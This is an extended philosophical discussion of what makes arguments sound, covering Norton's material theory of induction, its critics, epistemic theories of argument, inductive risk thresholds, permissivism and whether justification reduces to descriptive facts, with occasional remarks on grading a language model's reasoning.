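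Curie's inference starts with a sample of radium chloride that is monoclinic, like barium chloride. A crystalline substance generally has one form, so the conclusion is that all radium chloride is monoclinic. The risk is that radium chloride is an exception and has more than one form. Curie reduced this risk by saying that radium chloride crystallizes like barium chloride, instead of naming a system. Radium and barium are chemically very similar, and chemists knew that such elements tend to form salts with closely similar crystals. If radium chloride had a second form, barium chloride would probably have one too, and her comparison would still be right.

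Norton accepts that adding the principle as a premise makes the argument deductive if the conclusion is hedged: all samples are monoclinic unless they fall under the exceptions that "generally" allows for. But Curie dropped the hedge, which is an inductive step because the exceptions might apply.

In *Author's responses*, Norton (2021) made one correction to this account after criticism from Pat Corvini. He now limits Curie's conclusion to samples prepared under comparable conditions, because temperature, impurities or the walls of the vessel could affect how crystals form.

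### Turning a risky rule into a checkable fact

The theory is useful in practice because it gives people something to investigate. It is hard to judge how reliable "some As are B, so all As are B" is as a general rule, but chemists can investigate whether crystalline substances generally have one form and look for exceptions. If the evidence for that principle improves, so does the case for every inference that relies on it.

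Sometimes a background fact leaves only one possibility. Suppose we must continue the series 1, 3, 5, 7. The next number is 9 if these are the odd numbers, 11 if they are the odd primes with 1 included, and 2 if they are the decimal digits of 359/2645 (0.13572778…). Without more information, we have no good reason to choose any of these answers.

Galileo met this series when he studied falling bodies. In successive equal intervals of time, a body falls distances in the ratios 1 to 3 to 5 to 7. He also held that these ratios stay the same whatever unit of time one uses. Doubling the unit means adding the distances in pairs. The odd numbers give 1 + 3 = 4, 5 + 7 = 12 and 9 + 11 = 20, which are again in the ratios 1 to 3 to 5. The primes give 4, 12 and 11 + 13 = 24, which are in the ratios 1 to 3 to 6, so they do not meet this condition.

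According to Norton, the only laws that pass this test for every unit make the distance fallen in the interval ending at time t proportional to

tᵖ − (t − 1)ᵖ,

where p is some number greater than 0. The first two distances are in the ratio 1 to 3, so 2ᵖ − 1 = 3 and p = 2. The formula then becomes t² − (t − 1)² = 2t − 1, which gives the odd numbers. Galileo lacked the mathematics to prove this in general, though he could have tried a few alternatives and seen them fail. Once we know that the unit of time makes no difference, the first two numbers are enough to fix all the rest.

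This is a more developed account of factual support than Carnap's, because it explains why particular inferences in chemistry and physics are strong and what would weaken them. It also fits easily into a descriptive standard of soundness. A grader would ask whether the premises are true and whether some fact about the subject makes the conclusion probable given those premises. The grader would still need to check for omissions, such as the dry roofs in the wet streets example.

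### Do facts settle which standard to use?

*The Facts of the Matter* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2022) is a critical discussion of Norton's original paper, which appeared in the same journal. It is sympathetic to using different methods for different subjects. But it objects that the central disputes between theories of induction are about the proper aims and standards of induction, which are normative questions. Anyone who wants to use different methods for different subjects therefore has to explain how the features of a case determine which aims and standards apply to it.

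A standard puzzle in statistics illustrates the objection. Two experimenters each toss a coin and get nine heads and three tails. The first planned to toss twelve times, and the second planned to stop at the third tail. Classical statisticians ask how often a fair coin would produce at least nine heads under each plan, which is 7.3 percent of the time for the first and 3.3 percent for the second. By the customary 5 percent threshold, only the second experimenter has significant evidence that the coin favours heads. For a Bayesian, the plans make no difference, because the probability of the result is proportional to p⁹(1 − p)³ under either plan, where p is the coin's chance of landing heads.

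Both sides in this problem agree about the facts, so Reiss argues that methodological norms also play a part in induction. Norton answers that the two sides agree only about the facts of the experiment. Neither method is the default, so each side has to find further facts that justify using its method here. If there are none, one or both methods are unwarranted.

This reply works when a method relies on a false assumption about the coin. It is less convincing when both methods are mathematically correct but address different questions: how often a procedure would mislead people, and how probable a hypothesis is given the result. More facts about the coin might help us answer both questions, but would not help us decide which one to ask.

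### Reiss's other additions

Reiss also finds Norton's theory ambiguous. It could describe how scientists in fact make inferences or what justifies those inferences. He uses the word "drivers" to cover both and lists six that he thinks Norton leaves out: theories, idealisations, purposes, and ethical, methodological and conceptual norms.

Norton says he is concerned with justification and is not trying to reconstruct how scientists work. His theory can still provide a descriptive standard of soundness, because he holds that the justification consists of facts. His general answer to the list is that if no driver works everywhere, facts about a subject determine whether a given driver works there, and those facts provide the warrant.

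Reiss points out that early crystallographers relied on Haüy's theory, which was false. Norton replies that a theory warrants an inference only if it is true. Scientists who use an unproven hypothesis must later find evidence for it. On this view, a crystallographer who trusted Haüy could have made a well-warranted inference for a slightly wrong reason, because the weaker principle was true.

Idealisations are harder, since people use them knowing they are false. Reiss borrows an example from the statistician David Freedman. Suppose that 17 out of 100 contacts between officers and people on probation end in a citation for breaking the rules. If the contacts are independent, the standard error of this 17 percent is 3.8 percentage points. If one citation makes the next more likely, the standard error could be 5.8 points. Reiss thinks both models are idealisations, and the purpose determines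 which one is good enough.

Norton allows an idealisation to warrant an inference if its falsehoods don't compromise that inference. For example, cosmologists assume matter is spread evenly through the universe. This is accurate enough for calculating the universe's temperature in earlier epochs, but not for explaining how galaxies formed, because they grew from the slight unevenness that the assumption ignores. Someone's purpose determines which of these inferences they care about, but not whether the assumption is accurate enough for it. This seems right, provided someone has said how much error the conclusion can tolerate.

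Norton treats ethical norms similarly. People had good reason to worry that the first atomic bomb might start a chain reaction that would destroy the planet. This worry should have affected what they did, and perhaps how much support they required before testing the bomb, but it did not change how strongly the physics supported the conclusion that the test was safe.

Norton relies on one principle about what people are justified in believing. If someone is justified in believing certain propositions, and these strongly support a conclusion, then she is justified in believing the conclusion. He considers this close to a truism, and it may be one, but it adds to his account of support. Without it, what Curie should believe would not follow from the facts about crystals.

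### The fact and knowledge of the fact

Patrick Skeels, another critic, thinks that Norton wavers between two theories. In some passages a fact justifies an inference even if nobody knows the fact, while in others people have to know the fact before they can learn anything by induction. Norton replies that his one theory answers two questions. An inference is good if a fact warrants it, but someone has to know that fact to know that the inference is good.

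Suppose an apprentice melts one lump of bismuth and concludes that all bismuth melts at the same temperature. He has never heard of elements and would have drawn the same conclusion about wax. By Norton's first answer, his inference about bismuth is good. But he can't tell that it is better than the one about wax, so it would be unwise to trust his next generalisation. As with the doctor's lucky hunch, an argument can meet a descriptive standard without giving us much reason to trust the person making it.

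Facts are also hard to establish without induction, so it is unclear how anyone gets started. David Hume is usually credited with the general form of this problem. No deductive argument can show that an inductive rule will keep working, because it might fail. Arguing from its past success is circular if we rely on the same rule to do so. If we rely on a different rule, we have to justify that one too, and so on without end.

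Norton doesn't have to justify a universal rule of induction, but he does need facts to warrant each induction, and those facts may themselves be known by induction. Chemists, for example, know by induction that elements are uniform, and further facts warranted that induction. In 2003 Norton argued that no one had shown this regress to be harmful. Tracing the reasons for one fact back to others is ordinary scientific work, and the chain may end in plain facts of experience. He admitted that how it ends was an open question.

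Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn object that each warranting fact needs a more general one to support it, until the last assumptions are so general that they can only support themselves. Norton denies that science has this structure. In his view, the facts of a mature science support each other in a large network, so tracing the reasons for any one of them leads to more reasons, and sometimes back to the original fact. He finds this no more worrying than a building in which every beam is properly supported.

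Circular support among claims is less troubling when the circle is large and includes many observations, though even then it doesn't prove that the claims as a whole are right. Someone grading one argument about bismuth can reasonably take the rest of chemistry for granted, but a grader in a field without settled facts may have nothing comparable to rely on.

### What a grader has to know

If Norton is even roughly right, any person or program grading a language model's stated reasoning has to know the subject, because checking the form of an inductive argument is not enough. A logician who knew no chemistry could not tell the bismuth argument from the wax argument. Asking the arguer which fact warrants the step helps, because the grader can look up the answer. But someone still has to know whether the claim is true and whether it is the right kind of fact. Graders who disagree about the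 subject will give different grades, as the theist and the atheist would for the study of prayer.

Alan Baker suggests the less demanding approach of accepting the familiar forms by default until a counterexample turns up. We use a default like this when we expect lightning to strike the tallest object, although it sometimes doesn't. Norton replies that a default has to be right most of the time, and that "all observed Fs have been G, so the next F will be G" will almost always fail if we can substitute any terms we like for F and G. The form looks reliable in textbooks because their examples, such as green emeralds, are hand-picked.

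However, people don't pick the terms of their arguments at random either. They talk about green emeralds and hardly ever about grue ones, so the default might do better in practice than Norton's reply suggests. How much better would depend on who was making the arguments, so a grader who had found the default reliable for chemists would have to check it again before using it on a language model.

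## Soundness as good reason to believe the conclusion

The doctor with the lucky hunch and the apprentice who melted one lump of bismuth both had arguments that met a descriptive standard, but neither had much reason to trust the conclusion. Defenders of a normative standard care about that reason, because people argue to give each other reasons for belief. On their view, a sound argument is one whose conclusion the audience ought to accept, or has good reason to accept.

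### Reasons for a particular person

Feldman (2005), in *Useful Advice and Good Arguments*, imagines tossing a coin and not looking at it. He could argue that it landed heads or tails and did not land tails, so it landed heads. He could also argue that it landed heads or tails and did not land heads, so it landed tails. Both arguments are valid and one has true premises, so one is deductively sound. But neither gives him a reason to believe its conclusion, because he has no reason to accept its second premise.

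Whether an argument gives someone a good reason to believe its conclusion can depend on what that person knows. Bowell and Kemp, in *Critical Thinking*, describe two men, Bert and Barney, who can't see a coin at the bottom of a cup of coffee. Barney knows that the coin is weighted so that it lands tails down almost every time, but Bert doesn't. The argument "the coin landed tails down, so it landed heads up" therefore gives Barney, but not Bert, a good reason to accept its conclusion.

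Bowell and Kemp keep the word "sound" for arguments with true premises, and call the property they are after rational persuasiveness. An argument is rationally persuasive for a person when

- it is valid or inductively strong;
- the person reasonably believes its premises;
- the person's other evidence does not defeat it, if it is inductive.

They illustrate the last condition with an argument about a woman called Jane. Almost all residents of Inverness own something woollen, and Jane lives in Inverness, so she probably owns something woollen. Someone who also knows that Jane is violently allergic to wool can believe both premises and reasonably reject the conclusion.

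This is the total evidence requirement again. Here it follows from what soundness is, so it needs no separate defence, whereas in the descriptive definition it looked like a norm rewritten as a clause. A person who knows about the allergy has, all things considered, no good reason to think that Jane owns any wool. The good-reason definition also settles whose beliefs count by admitting only reasonable ones, though it may still excuse the doctor for not asking about her patient's household.

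The normative view also deals with the case of the ambulance driver, who admitted to speeding and still asked whether he ought to have slowed down. If "sound" means that one ought to accept the conclusion, then deciding whether an argument is sound includes deciding whether one ought to accept its conclusion, so that question can't remain open afterward.

Whether reasoning is sound does not depend on whether it convinces people. Bowell and Kemp note that an argument can be rationally persuasive for someone who is unmoved by it. Biro and Siegel (2006), in *In Defense of the Objective Epistemic Approach to Argumentation*, add that if persuasion were the test, "He succeeded in persuading by using a bad argument" would be meaningless. If an argument persuades no one because a party is too loud for anyone to hear it, the argument is no worse. Biro and Siegel also think that trying to persuade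 someone by argument involves offering reasons, so the aim of giving reasons comes first. Siegel (2023), in *Arguing with Arguments*, accepts that people can legitimately judge arguments in several ways, including by whether they settle a dispute, but he gives priority to how far the premises warrant belief in the conclusion.

Philosophers call accounts of this kind epistemic theories of argument. Lumer, in *The Epistemic/Epistemological Theory of Argument*, says they share the idea that arguments are supposed to produce knowledge or justified belief. Aikin, in *Three Objections to the Epistemic Theory of Argument Rebutted*, contrasts Alvin Goldman's version, which is social and concerned with truth, with Feldman's, which is about an individual's evidence. Goldman (2003) warns that it is tricky to say exactly how good arguments relate to norms of belief.

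### Getting the definition right

Feldman had tried to say it in "Good Arguments" (1994). Russell (1997), in *Good Arguments and Fallacies*, follows him through several definitions and ends with one of his own. In slightly simplified form, an argument is good for a person S if and only if

1. S is justified in believing that its premises are all true together;
2. it is valid or inductively strong;
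3. nothing defeats S's justification for the conclusion;
4. S is justified in believing that the premises are properly connected to the conclusion.

The word "together" is needed because a person can have good reason to believe each premise without having good reason to believe they are all true. If exactly one of 100 lottery tickets will win, a person has good reason to believe that any particular ticket will lose, but not that all 100 will. In a less extreme case, twenty independent premises that are each 95 percent probable have only a 36 percent probability of all being true, so a long argument can fail even though every premise is probable on its own.

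The fourth condition comes from Feldman's example of someone who knows the premises of a long derivation but can't see how the conclusion follows. The derivation is valid, yet it gives him no reason to believe the conclusion. Feldman then dropped the second condition and kept the fourth. Russell thinks the resulting definition is too generous. An argument may switch between two senses of a word so subtly that a person is justified in thinking it works. By Feldman's definition, it could be a good argument for that person, but Russell says it has a serious flaw and isn't a good argument for anyone.

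If every chemist the apprentice had met told him that wax was an element, he would have good reason to think that a few samples supported a conclusion about all wax, but they still wouldn't support it. Russell's second condition excludes this argument, and Norton would check that condition by looking at the chemistry. Russell's definition is therefore partly descriptive. This seems hard to avoid, because otherwise a bad inference could become good just because trustworthy people were wrong about it.

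Russell also distinguishes having a justification for a belief from having an excuse for it. Suppose all the experts on reasoning believed that a fair coin was less likely to land heads after ten heads in a row. A novice who followed them would have an excuse for believing this, but Russell denies that he would be justified, just as innocent ignorance can excuse an act without making it right.

Another choice is whether to judge an argument by the reasons people actually use or by those they could have used. Biro and Siegel discuss an example from David Sanford, in which someone argues that Twardowski attended the University of Texas because he belongs to a club whose members all did. The club has a bylaw that admits only people who studied there, but the arguer has never heard of it. He believes that all the members attended because he has asked each of them, including Twardowski. Sanford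 says that the arguer begs the question, meaning that his premise already depends on his conclusion. Biro and Siegel are willing to say this of the arguer but not of the argument, because anyone could learn the premise by looking up the bylaw, without first learning where Twardowski studied.

They call their theory objective because an argument's quality in a given situation doesn't depend on what its user believes. But it judges an argument separately from the person using it, much as the descriptive view did with the doctor's lucky hunch. If reasons only need to be available, the doctor also has a good argument, since she could have asked about the household. The objective theory therefore loses some of the advantage the normative view had in her case.

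### Must the premises be true?

Bowell and Kemp allow a rationally persuasive argument to have a false premise. If Barney's coin is weighted to land tails down but this time lands heads down, it is still reasonable for him to believe that it landed tails down. They compare him to a doctor who prescribes a drug that has cured a disease in over a million cases without side effects. If it makes the next patient ill, her belief that it would be safe was false, but she would have deserved criticism if she had ignored the evidence and withheld the drug.

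Charles Hamblin, an Australian philosopher, went further in *Fallacies* (1970). According to course notes from McMaster University, he considered three sets of criteria, which require the premises of a good argument to be true, known to be true, or simply accepted. He thought truth alone was too weak a requirement, because an unknown truth gives nobody a reason. He also thought it was too strong, because in practice an argument is good if it goes from accepted premises to its conclusion by an accepted kind of step, even if a premise is false. And he doubted that anyone can apply the test of truth from outside the dispute, since a bystander who declares a premise false is only adding another view. Hamblin calls truth and validity "onlookers' concepts" in a passage quoted in *Four Critical Essays on Argumentation*.

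Acceptance is a psychological fact, so this proposal turns a normative standard back into a descriptive one. It is also not a very good standard, because an argument from a common prejudice would be good for everyone who shared the prejudice. Feldman makes a similar objection to Brian Huss, who thinks people should use only premises and kinds of inference that everyone in the discussion accepts. People who are honestly trying to find the truth can still agree that a few cases prove a generalisation, and Huss's theory gives no basis for advising them against that inference.

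Huss objects that justification is an external standard, which people can't check just by asking what everyone in the room believes. Feldman agrees that it would not help to tell people to use only premises that will be popular in 500 years. But people can often tell whether they have good reason to believe something, and they can also be wrong about what others accept.

Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, two founders of informal logic (the study of everyday arguments), proposed a test that avoids Hamblin's difficulty: the premises must be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Suppose someone argues that a town should close a bridge because an engineer has found a crack in it. The premise is acceptable if the townspeople have good reason to believe the engineer, even if some of them refuse to. It is relevant if a crack bears on whether the bridge is safe. It may not be sufficient, since bridges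 can carry traffic for years with small cracks. Acceptability replaces truth in this test, and relevance and sufficiency together make up what this report calls support.

Johnson later came to think that dropping the requirement that premises be true was a mistake. In *The Problem Of Truth For Theories Of Argument* (1998) he reviews the reasons for dropping it. One reason, though not a strong one, is that a slightly false premise may do no harm. An argument with the premise that all the world's major cities held parties for the new year of 1998 might still be good even if Tokyo and Madrid did not. But the arguer could write "nearly all" instead, which would make the premise true and support the conclusion just as well.

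Johnson's main argument is that theorists who no longer require premises to be true still rely on the concept of truth. In their own textbook, he and Blair test a premise's relevance by supposing that it is true and asking what follows for the conclusion. They call premises inconsistent if they can't all be true together. They also treat arguing that a claim is true because many people believe it as a fallacy, and Johnson thinks it would no longer be one if acceptability were all that mattered. He has a point that these theories need the concept of truth, but it doesn't follow that every premise of a good argument has to be true. We can explain relevance by asking what would follow if a premise were true, without requiring it to be true. Johnson admits that he has not answered the opposing arguments in detail.

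A better defence of truth treats it as the aim of a good argument instead of a condition that every good argument must meet. When someone shows that a premise is false, the arguer has to withdraw the argument or repair it. He can't very well reply that the argument is still good because the premise was reasonable to believe. He may say that he argued well with the information he had, but this defends his performance rather than the argument. The aim of truth also explains why we value justified premises. They are more likely to be true than unjustified ones, and if they weren't, it would be hard to see why anyone should insist on them.

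On this account, truth still matters, even though Hamblin is right that people can check it only by using their own evidence. A person who asks whether a premise is justified is usually trying to find out whether it is true.

An argument can be good for one audience and bad for another, because what an audience has reason to accept depends on what it knows. An ancient astronomer may have had excellent reason to accept an argument that assumed the sun moves round the earth, but nobody has such a reason now. This relativism doesn't make every opinion as good as any other, because whether Bert has a reason to think the coin fell tails down doesn't depend on whether he thinks he has one.

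We lose a single grade that holds for everybody. Allen, in *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy*, shows how to keep such a grade alongside one that is relative to an audience. A theory can say that a good argument must have true premises, and that an argument good relative to an audience must have premises that the audience is justified in accepting as true. If the coin lands the other way, Barney's argument about it fails the first test but may pass the second. Anyone grading a language model's answer would have to say which grade they were giving and, if it was the second, whether the audience was the person who asked or someone who knew more.

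### How much support is enough?

All these definitions leave open how much support is "sufficient", to use Johnson and Blair's word. Bowell and Kemp say that rational persuasiveness comes in degrees. A low barometer and a west wind may both be reasons to expect rain, and the barometer may be the better one. But accepting a conclusion is usually a yes-or-no decision, so the person making it needs to know how much support to require.

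Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence alone can't settle whether to accept a hypothesis. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses that the evidence never makes certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concluded that scientists have to make value judgements in their work as scientists. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of accepting something false or rejecting something true.

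We can put numbers on this. Let p be the probability of a hypothesis H, a the cost of wrongly acting on H, and b the cost of wrongly failing to act on it. Acting is a mistake only if H is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p)a. Failing to act is a mistake only if H is true, so its expected cost is pb. Acting is the better choice when (1 − p)a is less than pb, which is to say when

p > a / (a + b).

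In the earlier example, a positive test and a sick relative gave the patient an 81 percent probability of illness. Suppose the treatment is a course of tablets, and leaving the illness untreated would be four times as bad as giving tablets to a healthy person. The ratio of a to b is 1 to 4, so the threshold is 0.2, and the doctor should prescribe the tablets. If the treatment is instead a dangerous operation, and operating on a healthy person would be nine times as bad as leaving the illness untreated, the threshold is 0.9, and the doctor should not operate, even though the evidence is the same.

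The formula gives Swinburne's threshold of one half when the two mistakes are equally bad. An old legal maxim says it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that a scientist need only report how probable hypotheses are, not accept or reject them, and other people can decide what to do. One of his reasons is that the same hypothesis bears on many decisions. Whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus matters more if it is for children than if it is for animals, so a probability would suit both uses, but a single verdict of "accept" or "reject" would not.

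Rudner anticipated a reply like this. He said that reporting a probability of 0.81 for H means accepting another hypothesis, that H has that probability, and the same question arises about that hypothesis. A Bayesian can answer that being 81 percent confident is different from accepting a theory about one's own confidence. That seems right, but the calculation still carries some risk. The doctor's 81 percent assumed that the test's error rates were correct, and it would have changed a good deal if the rates were different for people exposed at home. Somebody had to decide that the rates were reliable enough to use, and the consequences of getting them wrong could reasonably affect how carefully that person checked them.

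For the normative view, the formula separates two meanings of "ought to accept". If it means "ought to act on", the same argument can be sound for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe tablets and unsound for a surgeon deciding whether to operate, even though they have the same evidence. If it means "ought to believe to the degree that the evidence supports", the argument is either sound for both or unsound for both, and they differ only in what they do next. The second reading is more useful for grading arguments, because the first invites people to confuse practical reasons for a belief with evidence for it, which Feldman notes is easy to do. For example, someone might treat the danger of surgery as evidence that the patient is well, when it is only a reason not to operate.

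Jeffrey's advice also suits an arguer who doesn't know how the listener will use the conclusion, as is usually the case for a language model. "The probability that she is ill is about 81 percent" gives both the doctor and the surgeon more information than "She is probably ill", but it is an improvement only if the number is right.

### The same evidence and different starting points

Even a carefully reported probability depends on the probability the reasoner started with. Suppose two curators are examining a painting that may be by a famous artist. One starts by giving it a 20 percent chance of being genuine, because so many paintings of this kind are forgeries. The other starts at 50 percent. They then find a pigment that is four times as likely to turn up in a genuine painting as in a forgery. Each multiplies the odds that the painting is genuine by four, so the first curator arrives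 at 50 percent and the second at 80. If buying a forgery would be twice as bad as missing a genuine work, a curator should buy only when the probability that the painting is genuine is above two thirds, so only the second should buy it.

Philosophers who think both curators could be reasonable are called permissivists. Their opponents think any body of evidence makes exactly one attitude to a conclusion reasonable, so at least one curator has made a mistake.

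Roger White argues for this stricter view in "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005). In his example, a juror is told that the evidence makes it reasonable to believe that the defendant is guilty and also reasonable to believe that he is innocent. Someone offers her a pill that will give her one of the two beliefs at random. If either belief would be reasonable, she seems to have nothing to lose by taking the pill, and no reason to go through the evidence. But this is absurd, since a belief from the pill is no guide to whether he did it. White concludes that evidence can't permit both beliefs.

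A permissivist can reply that the juror is not free to choose what to believe. She has her own standards for weighing evidence, which she thinks are likely to lead her to the truth, and they may require her to believe that the defendant is guilty even if another juror's standards require the opposite. The pill would make her belief independent of the standards she trusts, so she has good reason to refuse it. Similarly, the curator who started at 50 percent must now be 80 percent confident that the painting is genuine, and can't stay at 50 percent just because a reasonable colleague ended up there.

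White's side can ask where the curator's standards came from. If training at another museum would have given him his colleague's suspicions, and those suspicions are just as reasonable as his own attitude, then his confidence looks like the effect of a pill he took years ago. The permissivist has to explain why the curator should go on trusting it. The permissivist can reply that everyone has to reason from some starting point and that nobody has found a neutral one. Carnap, for example, ended up with infinitely many inductive methods that learn from experience. But a right answer may exist even if nobody knows how to calculate it, so the failure to find a neutral starting point doesn't refute White.

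The disagreement is common even among specialists. Rea (2005), in *Hume's problem, epistemic deductivism and the validation of induction*, observes that statisticians from the same school who agree about the evidence may often disagree about the probability of a hypothesis. He makes this point against the philosopher Trudy Govier, who wants a theory of good argument to give different users the same result unless they disagree about the premises. Rea thinks people disagree just as much about what follows from the premises. He proposes adding the disputed step to the argument as a premise, such as "if a painting like this contains this pigment, it is 80 percent likely to be genuine". The rest of the argument is then deductive, and the more suspicious curator can say exactly which premise he rejects. This makes the disagreement easier to find but doesn't resolve it.

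Permissivists can still call some responses to the evidence unreasonable. Since the curators agree that the pigment is four times as likely in a genuine painting, both must become more confident that this one is genuine. A third curator who agreed with them about the pigment but became less confident would be unreasonable on either view. A grader can therefore check whether someone's confidence changed in the right direction and by the right amount without first deciding how confident they should have been at the start.

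More evidence would also bring the two curators closer together. A second, independent discovery of the same strength would bring them to 80 and 94 percent, and a third to 94 and 98. Both would be over the threshold after the second discovery, so they could agree to buy the painting even if they still disagreed about how suspicious they should have been at the start.

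## Whether good reasons are themselves descriptive facts

The two curators disagree about the painting, but both assume that some degrees of confidence in it are reasonable and others are not. That assumption may be a descriptive claim, as a claim about pigments is, even though it seems to be of a different kind. Having good reason to believe something might be a fact, such as the fact that one's evidence makes it probable. If so, the normative standard is a descriptive standard in different words, and supporters of the two standards have been disagreeing mostly about vocabulary. This question belongs to metaepistemology, which studies the nature of claims about knowledge and justified belief.

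### Replacing justification with psychology

The most radical descriptive proposal, which W. V. O. Quine made in "Epistemology Naturalized" (1969), gives up the notion of justification altogether. Philosophers since Descartes had tried to derive our knowledge of the world from sense experience by steps that could not go wrong, and Quine thought they had failed. Carnap could not complete his definitions of physical terms in sensory ones, and Hume had shown that no theory follows deductively from observations. Quine proposed that we "settle for psychology" and study how people actually get from the stimulation of their senses to a theory of the world.

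Kim (1988), in *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology?"*, agrees that the deductive project failed but denies that we must therefore give up justification. Quine considered only steps that preserve certainty. A philosopher could also allow steps that pass on a lower degree of justification, as inductive arguments do. Kim adds that if the study of justification were hopeless, it is unclear why its students should take up psychology rather than hydrodynamics or ornithology.

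Kim's main objection is that psychology studies what causes a belief, which is different from what supports it. The wet streets may cause the woman to believe that it rained, and they may also be evidence that it rained. The causal process depends on her brain and would differ in another species, but the evidence would be equally strong. Suppose a psychologist finds that people who see wet streets nearly always come to believe that it rained, and that people in some village who see a black cat nearly always come to expect bad luck. The psychologist's laws would cover both beliefs equally well, and nothing in them would show that one is better founded. In Kim's view, to call something evidence for a conclusion is to say that it makes the conclusion more reasonable to believe. So there is no evidence without justification, and no knowledge either, since knowledge requires justification.

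He also argues that Quine's psychologist could not even identify people's beliefs without using norms. To find out what a stranger believes, we have to interpret his words and actions, which we can do only if we assume his beliefs are largely rational. This argument seems weaker than the one about evidence, because a psychologist might treat "people's beliefs mostly fit together" as another regularity in how people think, without saying that their beliefs ought to fit together.

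Quine's essay revived interest in naturalism, the view that philosophy should proceed as part of natural science. But Roth writes in *The Epistemology of "Epistemology Naturalized"* that even philosophers friendly to naturalism deny that Quine made a plausible case that its methods can handle the problems of epistemology.

### Sally's open question

If we can't drop justification, perhaps we can define it in descriptive terms. The usual objection to such definitions is the open question argument, which G. E. Moore used in ethics in 1903. Suppose someone defines "good in itself" as "pleasant", and a critic agrees that a bully's enjoyment is pleasant but denies that it is good in itself. She may be wrong, but she plainly understands the word "good", so whether pleasant things are good in themselves is an open question, and the two expressions differ in meaning. By contrast, someone who agrees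 that Joe's sister has a daughter but denies that Joe is an uncle, because the child is a girl, doesn't understand the word "uncle". Whether Joe is an uncle is a closed question.

Heathwood (2018), in *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity*, applies this test to belief, defending a position he first took in 2009. He tries out the definition that a claim is reasonable for someone to believe if and only if it is likely to be true given her evidence. Sally sees wet streets in the morning and says that, given everything she knows, it very probably rained, but that it would not be reasonable for her to believe it did. Heathwood thinks she sounds as confused as the man who won't call Joe an uncle. Her remark makes sense if "reasonable" means "advantageous", as it might for someone who follows Pascal in believing in God as a bet, but it seems incoherent as a remark about evidence.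 Heathwood concludes that "reasonable", in this evidential sense, just means "probable on one's evidence". He thinks Moore's argument does succeed in ethics, so he holds that moral facts are irreducible but facts about justification are not.

Heathwood is open to other wordings of the definition. Richard Rowland objected to a similar one, on which a reason to believe something is any fact that raises its probability. Being in one's office today raises the probability of dying there today, but it hardly seems a reason to believe that one will. Heathwood replies that it is a very weak reason. Anyone who disagrees can instead define a reason to *increase one's confidence*, and the question will be just as closed. The wording also doesn't specify how probable a claim must be or what counts as a person's evidence.

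The best objection concerns the word "probable", which has to mean probable given the evidence rather than physically likely. A coin with tails on both sides is certain to land tails ten times in a row, but someone with every reason to think the coin is normal should not expect that. Heathwood accepts this. Terence Cuneo and Christos Kyriacou argue that this notion of probability is already normative. If so, the definition explains one norm by another. Heathwood answers that probability given the evidence is a relation like entailment. What a person's beliefs entail depends on what she believes, but not on what she wishes or on what anyone thinks she should do.

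Carnap spent years trying to specify such a relation, and his results make the comparison with entailment seem optimistic. After three black balls, the method he rejected gives a probability of 1/2 that the fourth is black, and the method he preferred gives 4/5. Someone who understands the word "reasonable" can agree that Carnap's preferred method gives 4/5 and still ask whether it is reasonable to be 80 percent confident, so the question is open. Telling her that 4/5 is the *correct* probability on her evidence would close the question, but it is hard to say what "correct" means here except that she ought to go by that probability. Heathwood can reply that one method captures the real relation and that we don't yet know which. He may be right, but his reply doesn't help a grader choose between 1/2 and 4/5.

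A closed question also may not prove a reduction. Kyriacou's *From Moral Fixed Points to Epistemic Fixed Points* starts from the idea that some moral claims are true in virtue of their concepts and still have substance, such as the claim that torturing children for fun is wrong. Someone who denied that claim would seem not to grasp what "wrong" means, and Sally's remark could be confused for the same reason. But it doesn't follow that "wrong" is shorthand for a list of cruelties. An open question doesn't rule out every reduction either. People who understood the word "water" could once wonder whether it was H₂O, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaepistemology*, some philosophers expect empirical science to discover what justification is in much the same way. The open question argument is therefore better evidence of what people mean by "justified" than of what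 justification is.

### Facts that bind whatever one wants

Cuneo's book *The Normative Web* (2007) takes the opposite side. Its central argument, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, is that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, meaning facts about what is justified, irrational or known. But there are epistemic facts, so there are moral facts. Critics find moral facts strange because they apply to people regardless of what those people want and don't fit easily into a scientific picture of the world. Cuneo supports the first premise by pointing out that facts about what we ought to believe have the same features. Anyone who denies that such facts exist also gives up any claim to have reasons for the denial.

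The review uses a variant of one of Cuneo's own examples to illustrate the feature of reasons that Cuneo cares about most, which is that some reasons for belief evidently don't come from anything the believer wants. A man wants always to believe the worst of a neighbour. One day he sees her rescue some children from a fire and can't help concluding that she is brave. His belief frustrates his goal, but it is still justified because he has excellent evidence for it.

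The reviewer doubts that we need irreducible facts to explain this. Smoke raises the probability of fire because of how smoke and fire go together in the world, which is not a normative matter. He imagines a book that accurately describes which methods catch the most fish. Intelligent cows would have no use for it, while intelligent seals would treat the same facts as advice. On this account, facts about evidence are like the facts in the book, and they guide us because we all have an interest in getting things right.

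Cuneo can answer that the man in the example, unlike a cow, has a reason to believe the truth about his neighbour even though he doesn't want it. But this answer works only if "he has a reason" means more than "his evidence makes it probable", which Heathwood denies. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* similarly argues that the parallel with morality will do little to persuade people who already doubt that any norm binds us whatever our aims. Cuneo's argument seems better at showing what that doubt commits people to than at showing that it is mistaken.

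### Reliability, goals and attitudes

Alvin Goldman proposed a different descriptive account, called reliabilism, in 1979. On this account, a belief is justified, roughly, if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. The doctor's groundless hunch about the household was therefore unjustified, even though it happened to be right, because hunches of that kind are usually wrong. Goldman wanted to state the conditions for justification without using words like "justified" or "reasonable", and we can count how often a process yields true beliefs without using such words.

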